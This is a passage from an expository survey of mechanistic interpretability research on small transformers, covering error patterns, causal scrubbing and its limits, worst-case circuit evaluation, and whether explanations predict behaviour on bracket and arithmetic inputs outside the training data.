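They did rule out one explanation that involved carries. Networks that label each token with its absolute position got no ten-digit sums right, while some networks that use the distances between tokens got 99.9%. Perhaps distances help because each column has to find its neighbour to receive a carry. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on addition without carries, in which 99 and 35 give 24. The networks with absolute positions still failed on longer numbers, so carries can't be the reason. (Charton and Narayanan credit later work by McLeish and colleagues, from 2024, with addressing the length problem through a way of encoding positions designed for the task.)

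A network's errors can look more regular in one sample of questions than in another. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a network to raise one number to the power of another and give the remainder after division by a third. At an early stage of training, it output 19 for all 10,012 sampled questions whose right answer was 91. But only 512 of these questions were distinct. When Africa and colleagues removed the repeats and drew a larger sample, the most common wrong answer was 1. The network still output 19 for questions of a common type, but 1 for unusual ones. They suggest that 1 may be its fallback for inputs unlike those in its training data.

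### The same mistakes from different mechanisms

Even a rule that fits every answer describes only what the network computes, not how. The base-27 Collatz network turns 53 into 10. It may halve 80 three times, or it may identify the type of number from the last binary digits of 53 and divide 80 by 8 in one step. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so the network's answers, right or wrong, cannot show which one it uses. Finding out would require looking for the intermediate values 40 and 20 in the activations, then patching them to see whether the answer changes.

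Charton and Narayanan did not look inside their networks, and they say it remains a mystery how networks that use odd bases recognise binary endings. They suspected that the networks first convert the number to binary, so they trained separate networks to convert between bases. Only 8 out of 108 reached 98% accuracy, which makes a full conversion unlikely. But a Collatz network needs only the last few binary digits to choose the loop lengths, and they didn't test whether a network can learn to find those.

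Charton concludes from the GCD networks' answers that they work like a sieve, learning to detect one prime after another. Recurrent networks gave similar results, although they process digits quite differently from transformers. The sieve therefore describes the order in which the networks learn divisors, but not how any network finds one.

Two methods that agree on every input fail on the same inputs, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to repair the network by changing a particular component. Methods that agree only on the inputs tested so far can differ on new ones, as some bracket checkers do. A network that makes no mistakes, like the complete Clock and Pizza networks, has no wrong answers to analyse.

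Sometimes the errors suggest a mechanism that nobody has checked yet. *Shattered Compositionality* trained small transformers to sort four numbers. When they failed, they often combined digits from different inputs. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, a network might write 6582 and 6689, with the last digits swapped. These mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of tests in which the last digits pointed to the opposite order from the hundreds digits, and in 3.6% when the two agreed. This suggests that the network compares digit positions in parallel instead of moving whole numbers. But the study looked only at inputs and outputs, and leaves finding the responsible circuits to future work.

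Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, combined the two approaches. They trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements, and found two mechanisms. Some networks combine neighbouring rearrangements, then combine the results, doubling the number of rearrangements covered with each layer. Others first compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, then find the correct order among the rest in a similar way. Networks of the same design could learn either mechanism, even when only the order of the training examples differed.

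Li and colleagues worked out in advance what activation patching and probes should show for each of several candidate algorithms. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read a particular quantity from the activations. The two methods always identified the same mechanism in a given network. Both kinds of network were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, so errors there would not have distinguished them.

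On longer sequences, the errors did differ. Networks that begin with the odd-or-even step still got that part right at lengths where they no longer got the order right. In the other networks, both failed at the same length. So it is sometimes possible to tell two mechanisms apart without inspecting the network, but one has to know which inputs to try and which property of the wrong answers to check. Once Li and colleagues had established this link, they classified further networks by their error patterns alone after 10,000 training steps, which is much less work than patching each one. They caution that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence, so a network could match one and still use an algorithm that wasn't among the candidates.

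## How can an explanation be tested on inputs too rare to move the average?

Wrong answers alone can't confirm an algorithm, so researchers also test it inside the network. Activation patching does this one step at a time, but an explanation usually has many steps, and each may be slightly wrong, so it is also worth testing them all together. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method for this in December 2022 called causal scrubbing, which gives the whole explanation a single score. That score is an average over inputs, so rare inputs barely affect it, just as they barely affect the average loss.

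### Scrambling whatever shouldn't matter

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) starts from a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed algorithm, and a matching between the two. Each matched part of the network is supposed to represent some feature of the input. If the explanation is right, replacing a part's output with its output on another input that has the same value of that feature should not worsen the network's performance.

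Their example is a network that reads three numbers and checks whether either of the first two is above 3. The proposed explanation is that part A detects whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the results. The third number and part C play no role. If this is right, part A's output on the input 5, 6, 7 should be interchangeable with its output on 8, 0, 4, because both inputs begin with a number above 3. Part C's output should be interchangeable with its output on any other input.

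Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation permits, all in the same run:

1. Draw a random input. Its right answer will serve to score the run.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that matters, draw another random input that agrees with the current one on that part's feature.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, with a new draw for each.
4. Give every part that supposedly doesn't matter its activations from a random input.
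5. Compute the network's answer from this patchwork, and average the loss over many runs.

The swaps use real activations from other inputs. Zeros or averages would also remove the information, but they can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and they remove variation that the network may depend on.

The score is

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)

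where the shuffled loss is what the network gets when its answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the scrambling did no harm on average. A score of 0% means that the explanation accounts for none of the connection between the network's inputs and its answers.

### The bracket checker

Redwood's main test case was a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as matched or unmatched. On random strings, its loss is 0.0003 and its accuracy is 99.99%.

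Brackets match if there are equally many of each kind and no bracket closes before one has opened. The string "())(()" has three of each, but its third bracket closes nothing. The network detects this by working from the right. For each position, it uses the proportion *p* of open brackets between that position and the end of the string. Two tests then settle the answer:

- The count test requires *p* to be exactly ½ for the whole string.
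- The horizon test requires *p* to be at most ½ from every position onwards.

In "())(()", the last three brackets are "(()", where *p* is ⅔, so the string fails the horizon test.

A head in the first layer computes *p*. At an open bracket, it spreads its attention almost evenly over that position and all positions to its right. Open and closing brackets contribute almost exactly opposite vectors, so their average is proportional to 2*p* − 1. Two later heads apply the count test, and another applies the horizon test by attending to positions that fail it.

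The team scrubbed increasingly detailed versions of this explanation. The table gives some of the results and, for comparison, two guesses that ignore the string. Some of the losses are calculated from the published scores or from the separate losses on matching and non-matching strings.

| What the explanation specifies | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, one applies the horizon test | 0.53 | 88% |
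| The count heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, and the count heads get *p* from the first-layer head | 0.56 | about 87% |
| The horizon head's input, position by position, with a refined *p* | 0.69 | 84% |
| Everything together | 1.22 | 72% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% |

Adding the check on the first bracket cut the loss on matching strings from 1.31 to 0.65. Later steps lowered the score, as expected, because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps and has more chances to be wrong. The full version combined up to 51 different strings in a single run.

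The evidence for some details is weaker than the scores suggest. Tracing the count heads' information back to the first-layer head recovered 88%, but the score was still 84% when the team replaced that head's output in the same experiment with its output on a random string. Only four points therefore depended on getting the head's role right.

### Worse than a constant guess

The 72% score corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the loss from ignoring the brackets altogether. About 26% of the random strings match, and a program that always gives "match" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of 0.57, or 87% on the same scale. The scale is generous because its zero point is a loss of 4.30, which results from assigning the network's extremely confident answers to the wrong strings.

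One of the Redwood researchers pointed out the comparison in a comment and conceded that the team should have published it, but defended the explanation. The researcher argued that scrubbing leaves the network as confident as before, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that a simple adjustment to lower its confidence would probably give a much better loss than a constant guess. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

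The accuracy figures partly support the defence. The scrubbed network with a loss of 0.56 was right on 87% of strings, while always answering "no match" would be right on 74% with almost the same loss. The explanation therefore captures something about the network that the loss doesn't show. But this test used one of the less detailed versions of the explanation, so its accuracy doesn't establish how well the full explanation works.

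A few months later, a member of the team wrote in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing* that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have found a score of 95% intuitively convincing, but he had no clear view of what a partly correct explanation is worth. But the method doesn't reject every explanation. Another commenter had used it to check the published explanation of modular addition and reported that the explanation held up quite well.

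### Why the score misses rare failures

Suppose an explanation of the bracket checker is wrong on 1 string in 10,000, and scrubbing raises the loss on those strings from almost 0 to 10. The average loss then rises by only 0.001, which lowers loss recovered by 0.001 ÷ 4.30, or about 0.02 of a percentage point. The team ran each experiment on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, and a sample that size would contain none of these strings 82% of the time.

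The full explanation is also far too coarse to account for the few strings in 10,000 that the network might get wrong, because the explanation's loss is about 4,000 times the network's original loss.

The choice of test data also removed the difficult cases. The network was trained on a mix of random and adversarial strings, but the team tested its explanation only on the random ones. The network struggled on the adversarial strings, and it is easier to explain why a network succeeds than to explain a mixture of success and failure. Starting with the easier case is a sensible way to develop a method, but it means the 72% applies to the part of the data with the fewest failures to explain.

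Rare inputs also help tell one feature from another. Most strings that pass the plain count test also begin with an open bracket, so tests with and without a check of the first bracket usually give the same result. The team noted that the first version's score of 88% did not indicate that it needed improvement. Two features that differ on only 1 input in 10,000 will get nearly the same score, and two that never differ in the data will get identical scores.

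Even a plainly false explanation can score 100%. One such explanation of the one-layer adder is that it always outputs the right sum, when in fact it fails on cascades. Scrubbing then replaces its output on 445+555 with its output on any question with the same right answer, such as 400+600. The loss falls on some questions and rises on others, but the average stays the same because the swaps only move outputs between questions with the same right answer. The explanation therefore recovers all of the loss.

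*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) shows that a false explanation can score perfectly when increases and decreases in error cancel out in the average. In one example, a program should add up a row of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is 2 too high. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random, which changes the error to 0 in a quarter of cases and 4 in another quarter, and leaves it at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the errors on each input separately would have shown that the explanation was false.

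Cancellation can occur only where the network already makes errors, because scrambling can't improve a perfect answer. This makes it a particular risk on rare high-loss inputs, where almost any swap lowers the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend examining individual samples instead of the average. Chan and colleagues preferred the average because comparing input by input would require an explanation to account for any noise in the network's behaviour as well (*Causal Scrubbing*, appendix).

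Testing an explanation part by part helps locate mistakes but doesn't remove the averaging. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that decides whether a list of either-or conditions can all hold at once. It requires each step of the proposed algorithm to match the corresponding layer, both alone and combined with the steps before it, because small errors can build up. But each match only has to hold with probability at least 1 − *ε* on inputs from a given distribution. If *ε* is 0.01, the algorithm may be wrong about every input in a class that makes up 1% of the data.

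### Building the inputs that should fail

It is better to test a rare class by generating examples than by random sampling, which takes about 10 million draws to collect 1,000 examples of a 1-in-10,000 class. Quirke and Barez did this on a small scale when they predicted high loss on long cascades and then measured it. A fair test also needs inputs that fall just outside the class. The adder should fail on 445+555 and succeed on 435+555, where the tens sum to 8 and the carry chain breaks. If it fails on both, the explanation has picked out the wrong class.

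Causal scrubbing also needs generated inputs to test rare features. It can swap activations only between inputs in the dataset, and an input with a feature that occurs once in a million inputs will probably have no match in a dataset of 100,000. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest producing matching inputs by a method other than searching the dataset.

The Redwood researcher who regretted trusting the scores proposed using the explanation to produce adversarial examples, which is a more demanding test. Scrubbing could still guide the search for an explanation, but the explanation would count as a success only if it let people do something they couldn't do otherwise. Stevinson and colleagues passed a test of this kind when they derived an attack on a modular addition network from its frequencies.

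The bracket explanation is detailed enough to test this way. The signal for the horizon test is weakest when *p* exceeds ½ at only one position, by as little as possible, in a string that passes the count test and starts with an open bracket. One such string is "())(" followed by 18 matched pairs of brackets. From the fourth bracket onwards, 19 of the 37 brackets are open, so *p* is 0.5135. At every other position, *p* is at most 0.5.

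The real head also makes this string harder than the simple account suggests, because it attends slightly to brackets on its left. If 5% of its attention goes to the first three brackets, one of which is open, the proportion it computes falls to 0.5045, which removes two thirds of the margin. The network should therefore fail on strings like this before it fails on strings that break the horizon test by a wide margin. If it handles them perfectly and fails elsewhere, the explanation is missing something important, regardless of its loss-recovered score.

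### Scoring a circuit on its worst inputs

Researchers can also keep the usual tests but report the worst case instead of the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits, two from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and one from a small attention-only model. For each task, they ran all million combinations of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 inputs used for scrambling, with everything outside the circuit scrambled, and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the full network's.

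Their measure, the KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the network's probability for a token and the circuit's, weighted by the network's probabilities. It is 0 when the two give the same probabilities. At a divergence of 5, the circuit typically gives the network's preferred tokens about 1/150 of the probability the network gives them.

| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst found |
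|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a span of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Name the next parameter in a program's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

In the last task, the network completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The circuit did worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but active in these. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same scrambling input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to output "file" even though the original question didn't contain it.

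The worst cases in the year task followed a predictable pattern. A span that starts in a year ending in 94 has only five valid endings in the same century, while the scrambling input, ending in 01, has 98. If a circuit gave equal probability to all 98 endings and the network gave equal probability to the five, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3. For a year ending in 98 it would be 4.6, fairly close to the worst value found. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the network agreed on the most likely answer.

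Some of the poor scores reflect a harsher test. The original datasets paired each input with a similar scrambling input, often differing only in the names, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed them freely. The worst case they found is also only the worst in their sample. They calculate that bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes about 1,050 independent samples, and bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000, but neither bound would rule out a failure on 1 input in 10,000. Proof would avoid this limit, and the goal of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

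A circuit can also match the network closely on ordinary inputs but give the right answer where the network is wrong. Such a circuit describes how the network does the task but leaves out whatever caused the mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues for testing circuits on the network's natural errors. This test is essential for rare failures, and a circuit that corrects the errors should count as failing it.

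### Letting an opponent choose the swaps

Random swaps can make an explanation score higher than it should, as Redwood's experiments show. The horizon head receives the sum of several earlier outputs at each position. The explanation recovered 77% when the team drew this sum from one string per position, and 84% when they drew its terms from separate strings. The second version was more specific and should have scored lower, but mixing the terms had diluted stray signals that would otherwise have pushed the head towards "no match".

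The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* proposes an opponent who may add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most. The scrubbing then makes only those swaps that both the original explanation and the opponent's version permit. Here the opponent would require drawing the terms together, and the score would return to 77%. The proposal is incomplete because an opponent may divide the network's computation in a way that is incompatible with the original diagram, and the team found no general way to combine the two.

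A later variant lets the opponent choose the most damaging set of swaps the explanation allows. Scheurer's team thought that taking the worst loss instead of the average would prevent cancellation, but would give less information about how wrong an explanation is. For rare failures, the opponent would also have to choose the input, since a damaging swap on a rare string still barely changes an average over all strings. The test then becomes a search for adversarial examples, with the same difficulties.

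### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass every test. Single ablations can miss redundant components, as they did in the subtraction network, so two researchers might find different circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how severe this problem can be in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

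They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found 45,543 readings, an average of 536 per circuit. They also took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to patching exactly as each algorithm's intermediate values should. They found 159 such placements in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

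As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

Having so many explanations does not make failures harder to predict on XOR. It has only four inputs, and all 45,543 explanations give the right answer on each, so they all predict no failures. Many also describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The ambiguity becomes serious when the tests cover only a sample of inputs and leave out the rare ones.

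Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that helps predict and control the network, whether or not it is unique. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves many circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network exchanges the two simplest explanations, so simplicity doesn't distinguish them. A third reply is to tighten the tests by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a justification for everything it leaves out. People who believe that a network really implements one particular algorithm need something like this to get evidence that singles it out.

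The pragmatic reply is the most convincing for rare failures, but only if the explanation makes predictions about the rare inputs. Predicting only ordinary behaviour does not justify the same tolerance.

Studies of larger models disagree about whether the competing explanations are really different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different components in language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, but exchanging one for another did not change the function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found alternatives more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low. If the same holds for small networks, a high-confidence error may be easier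 to trace to one cause than a low-confidence error.

Researchers can also compare the methods of two networks without first working out either one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no consistent difference, the two networks probably share a method.

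They calibrated the comparison on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01. So the comparison detects both broad and finer differences in method. But some of the variants were only 96% accurate, and two networks that share a method in this sense could still fail on different inputs. Two adders that differ only on long cascades would probably look equivalent unless the comparison included cascades.

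## Can an explanation predict behaviour on inputs unlike the training data?

An explanation could reveal failures on inputs outside the training distribution if the algorithm it describes also applies to those inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this with 270 small transformers that check strings of brackets. They used the networks' attention on strings like those in the training data to predict how each network would treat a kind of string missing from that data.

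### Two rules that fit the same data

The strings contain up to 40 round brackets, and the network accepts or rejects each one. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Two rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a string if its final depth is 0, which means that it has equally many brackets of each kind.
- The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below 0, as it does when a bracket closes before one has opened.

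Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could classify all of them correctly using either rule. The test set contained 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. One is "))((", whose depth goes −1, −2, −1, 0. The counting rule accepts it because its depth ends at 0, but the nesting rule rejects it because its depth falls below 0 at the first bracket.

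Strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting are common. Of all strings of 20 brackets, 17.6% have equal counts, and only one in 11 of those is properly nested. A network that only compares the counts would therefore wrongly accept ten strings of this length for every one it rightly accepts. The training data contained no improperly nested strings with equal counts only because Li and colleagues left them out.

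All 270 networks classified at least 99% of strings of familiar kinds correctly. The nesting rule requires rejecting all the test strings, but the share that each network rejected ranged from 0% to 100%.

### The third group

Sixty-six networks accepted every test string and scored 0%. Another 28 scored at least 90%, though only three rejected every string. Li and colleagues take these clusters as evidence that following a rule is all or nothing. Their figures only partly fit this, since just 53% of the networks settled stably at 20% or below or at 80% or above.

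They also found a small cluster that nobody had planned for. These networks scored about 55% and made nearly identical judgments. They accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, and about 55% of the test strings happen to begin with a closing bracket. The table compares this first-symbol rule with the other two:

| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
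|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | accept |
| ((() | 1, 2, 3, 2 | reject | reject | accept |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accept | reject | reject |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | accept |

The first-symbol rule would score 75% on the familiar data, since it would be right on every matching string but only half of the others. These networks scored at least 99% there, so they must use a better method on familiar strings and the first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar ones.

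Li and colleagues suggest that the fallback comes from a circuit that was useful early in training, and that the network later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but was never trained to do so on others. Indirect evidence is consistent with this. These networks all have one layer and were trained without weight decay, and weight decay tends to remove unneeded circuits. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have passed through a stage with the same 55% score.

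This cluster is the study's most worrying result for rare failures. The researchers designed the data around two rules and knew to look for them, yet some networks followed a different rule.

### What decided which rule a network learned

The number of layers had the largest effect. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and 61 of the 66 networks that scored 0% had one layer. This is probably because the network has to compute the nesting depth at each position and then check whether any depth is negative. A single attention layer can read only the brackets, not the depths computed from them. The one-layer adder has the same limitation.

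Two-layer networks mostly leaned towards nesting, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied the most. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. If weight decay favours simple rules, which rule is simpler depends on the network. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

In the most extreme cases, changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, moved the score by more than 90 percentage points. Someone who knew the network's design, training data and accuracy on familiar strings still could not have predicted which rule it would follow.

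### Predicting the rule from attention

The networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head spreads its attention from that position. They call a position a violation if the depth there is below 0. A nesting head (their term is hierarchical head) is one whose attention separates violations from all other positions, by giving every violation more attention than every other position, or less. A head qualifies if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. There are two main types:

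- Violation-detecting heads consistently attend more to violations.
- Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends below depth 0, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

Of the networks with nesting heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% only violation-detecting heads and 8% both. No network had a nesting head in its first layer, so one-layer networks had none.

Networks with nesting heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. To measure how well this works as a prediction, Li and colleagues used the AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared three predictors, first on random splits of the networks and then with every network of one depth and weight decay held out:

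| Predictor | Random split | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When many networks with the same settings are already available, the settings predict the rule better than the attention does. The attention becomes useful when the settings are new, though a score of 0.73 is well above chance but far from reliable. The simple statistics, which include how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, also predict the rule slightly better than the nesting heads do. Understanding what the heads track therefore makes the prediction easier to interpret but not more accurate.

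Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that follows sentence structure moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules give the same question for every training sentence. A network's attention to the main clause's verb on familiar sentences predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, which rule it would follow.

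### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A head whose presence predicts that a network follows the nesting rule does not necessarily help the network do so. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the attention in every head with uniform attention, which weights all earlier positions equally. Networks that had violation-detecting heads on the test strings then followed the rule less closely, while networks that had sign-matching heads on those strings followed it more closely.

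The definition of a sign-matching head suggests why. Every test string ends at depth 0, so the head attends to positions that are not violations rather than to the evidence that the string is badly nested. This does no harm on familiar strings, because the count alone determines the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

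This result depends on classifying heads by what they do on the test strings. The prediction uses what heads do on familiar strings, and when Li and colleagues classified them that way, ablating heads of either type tended to lower the score. So most of the evidence for harmful heads concerns heads that are sign-matching on the new strings, which a researcher with only familiar data could not have identified with confidence.

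Heads can also change their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. Only 77% of the heads that track nesting on familiar strings still do so on the test strings. Some of those track it in the opposite way, since 25% of sign-matching heads switch to attending to violations. If the 77% also holds for sign-matching heads, only about half of them behave on the test strings as their description predicts.

The effect of ablating attention on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on other strings. Making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

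### The case for judging explanations by prediction

Li and colleagues argue from these results that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs, even if the structure it describes doesn't cause that behaviour. Users of a network need to know the conditions under which it may fail, just as engineers publish those conditions for an instrument. For that purpose, it matters less whether the heads are truly the mechanism. Philosophers of science call this position instrumentalism, the view that theories exist to predict observations and need not describe hidden reality.

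They also point out that other sciences rely on correlations. Geneticists have linked red hair to differences in painkiller tolerance through observation, while experiments that edit a single gene can disturb unrelated processes. Ablating part of a network can likewise disturb more than the experimenter intended. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* makes the related proposal that trustworthy interpretation could reveal faulty mechanisms that accuracy scores miss.

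The argument for testing predictions is convincing, because an explanation that fits every ablation but predicts wrongly on new inputs is of little use against rare failures. The argument for doing without causal evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues could check their correlation because they had hundreds of comparable networks and had already run them on the test strings, whereas people who use a network usually have only one. Li and colleagues also defined a nesting head using their advance knowledge of which two rules would disagree. Examining the heads could not have revealed the first-symbol rule, and it doesn't show which individual strings a network will get wrong.

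### Attention patterns that mislead

A correlation between attention and behaviour is also a weak basis for describing a single network's algorithm. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for networks that generate brackets of several types, where each closing bracket must match the type of the one it closes. The obvious method is to attend to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Earlier studies had found this pattern in trained networks, and it is easy to see in an attention plot.

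A two-layer transformer can do the task perfectly with uniform attention. For example, the first layer can compute each bracket's type and depth, so that an opening bracket and its partner contribute exactly opposite vectors to the second layer. In "{()", the two round brackets cancel and leave only the curly one, so the second layer can rule out any closing bracket but a curly one. Because the attention is the same for every string, it doesn't reveal this method.

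Wen and colleagues also showed, for networks with this kind of first layer, that this cancellation is essential if the network is to be right at every length. Compare "{" and "(", each followed by many copies of "()". If a matched pair left a remainder *r*, then after *n* pairs the total would be

*v* + *n* × *r*

where *v* is the contribution of the unmatched bracket. The network rescales this total to a fixed size before using it. As *n* grows, *v* becomes a vanishing part of the total, and the network can no longer tell whether to close with a curly bracket or a round one. So *r* has to be zero. For strings of a limited length, a small remainder does no harm, but the amount the network can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/length.

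In practice, training produced many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starting points, and all networks in these experiments got at least 97% right on strings of the training length. On one test string, the average difference between two networks' attention patterns was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. Most patterns did not resemble the obvious method.

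Some patterns that were easy to read were irrelevant to the task. One network learned to copy its input, which requires only passing each token forward, but its attention focused on closing brackets. Someone who saw only the attention would have inferred a rule about closing brackets that the network didn't need.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds that depth and other properties of a bracket string can be readable in a network's activations without the network using them. A probe that reads the depth correctly is therefore not evidence that the network's answer depends on it.

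Some prediction is still possible in Wen's study. The balance condition, which concerns how the weights treat a matched pair, predicted performance on longer strings. Networks trained on strings shorter than 28 brackets did much worse on strings of 400 to 500. Networks with larger remainders had lower accuracy, and adding a penalty that reduced the remainder improved it. The condition comes from an argument about why the method must fail at greater lengths, so it also identifies what to repair.

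### Simplified copies that diverge

Researchers often simplify a network before explaining it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most, or by replacing each activation with the nearest of a few typical ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified networks still behave like the originals on new inputs.

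Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10. The networks were perfect on familiar strings, nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested deeper than 10. The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys, the lists of numbers that determine where a head attends.

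A simplified copy with only four dimensions gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar kinds of string, but diverged considerably on new arrangements, which the original handled well. A copy with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Anyone who used these copies to predict the original's failures would have expected failures that don't occur.

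Another simplified copy of the model erred in the opposite direction. It gave all of the second layer's attention to the position with the highest score. The copy matched the original except on strings with brackets nested more than 10 deep, where it was slightly more accurate. An explanation based on this copy would have missed some of the original's failures, because the original could spread attention to wrong brackets even when it attended most to the right one.

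The likely reason is that the simplification keeps the strongest features and discards weaker ones that matter only in harder cases. The reduced networks still captured whether a depth was odd or even, which was mostly enough on familiar strings, but lost finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this effect in a network that had learned an easy and a hard feature. Two dimensions were enough to recover the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance unless at least four were kept. Statistics such as the share of variance explained give more weight to strong features, so they can be excellent even when the explanation omits a feature that a rare input requires.

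Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified copies of these networks were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier words reduced agreement with the original network on repeated words to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

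### When causal mechanisms predict errors

The strongest evidence for requiring causal tests comes from a language model. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted which answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, would be wrong on altered inputs. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, builds on activation patching:

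1. On familiar questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that carries an intermediate result. For the question whether a price lies within a range, this could be the result of comparing the price with one of the limits.
2. Run the model on the new question and save that part of its activations.
3. Copy it into runs on several familiar questions, and check how often the output becomes the answer that the saved result implies.

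If the copied activations reliably produce that answer, the model probably used its usual method on the new question, and the answer is more likely to be right. This test needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare.

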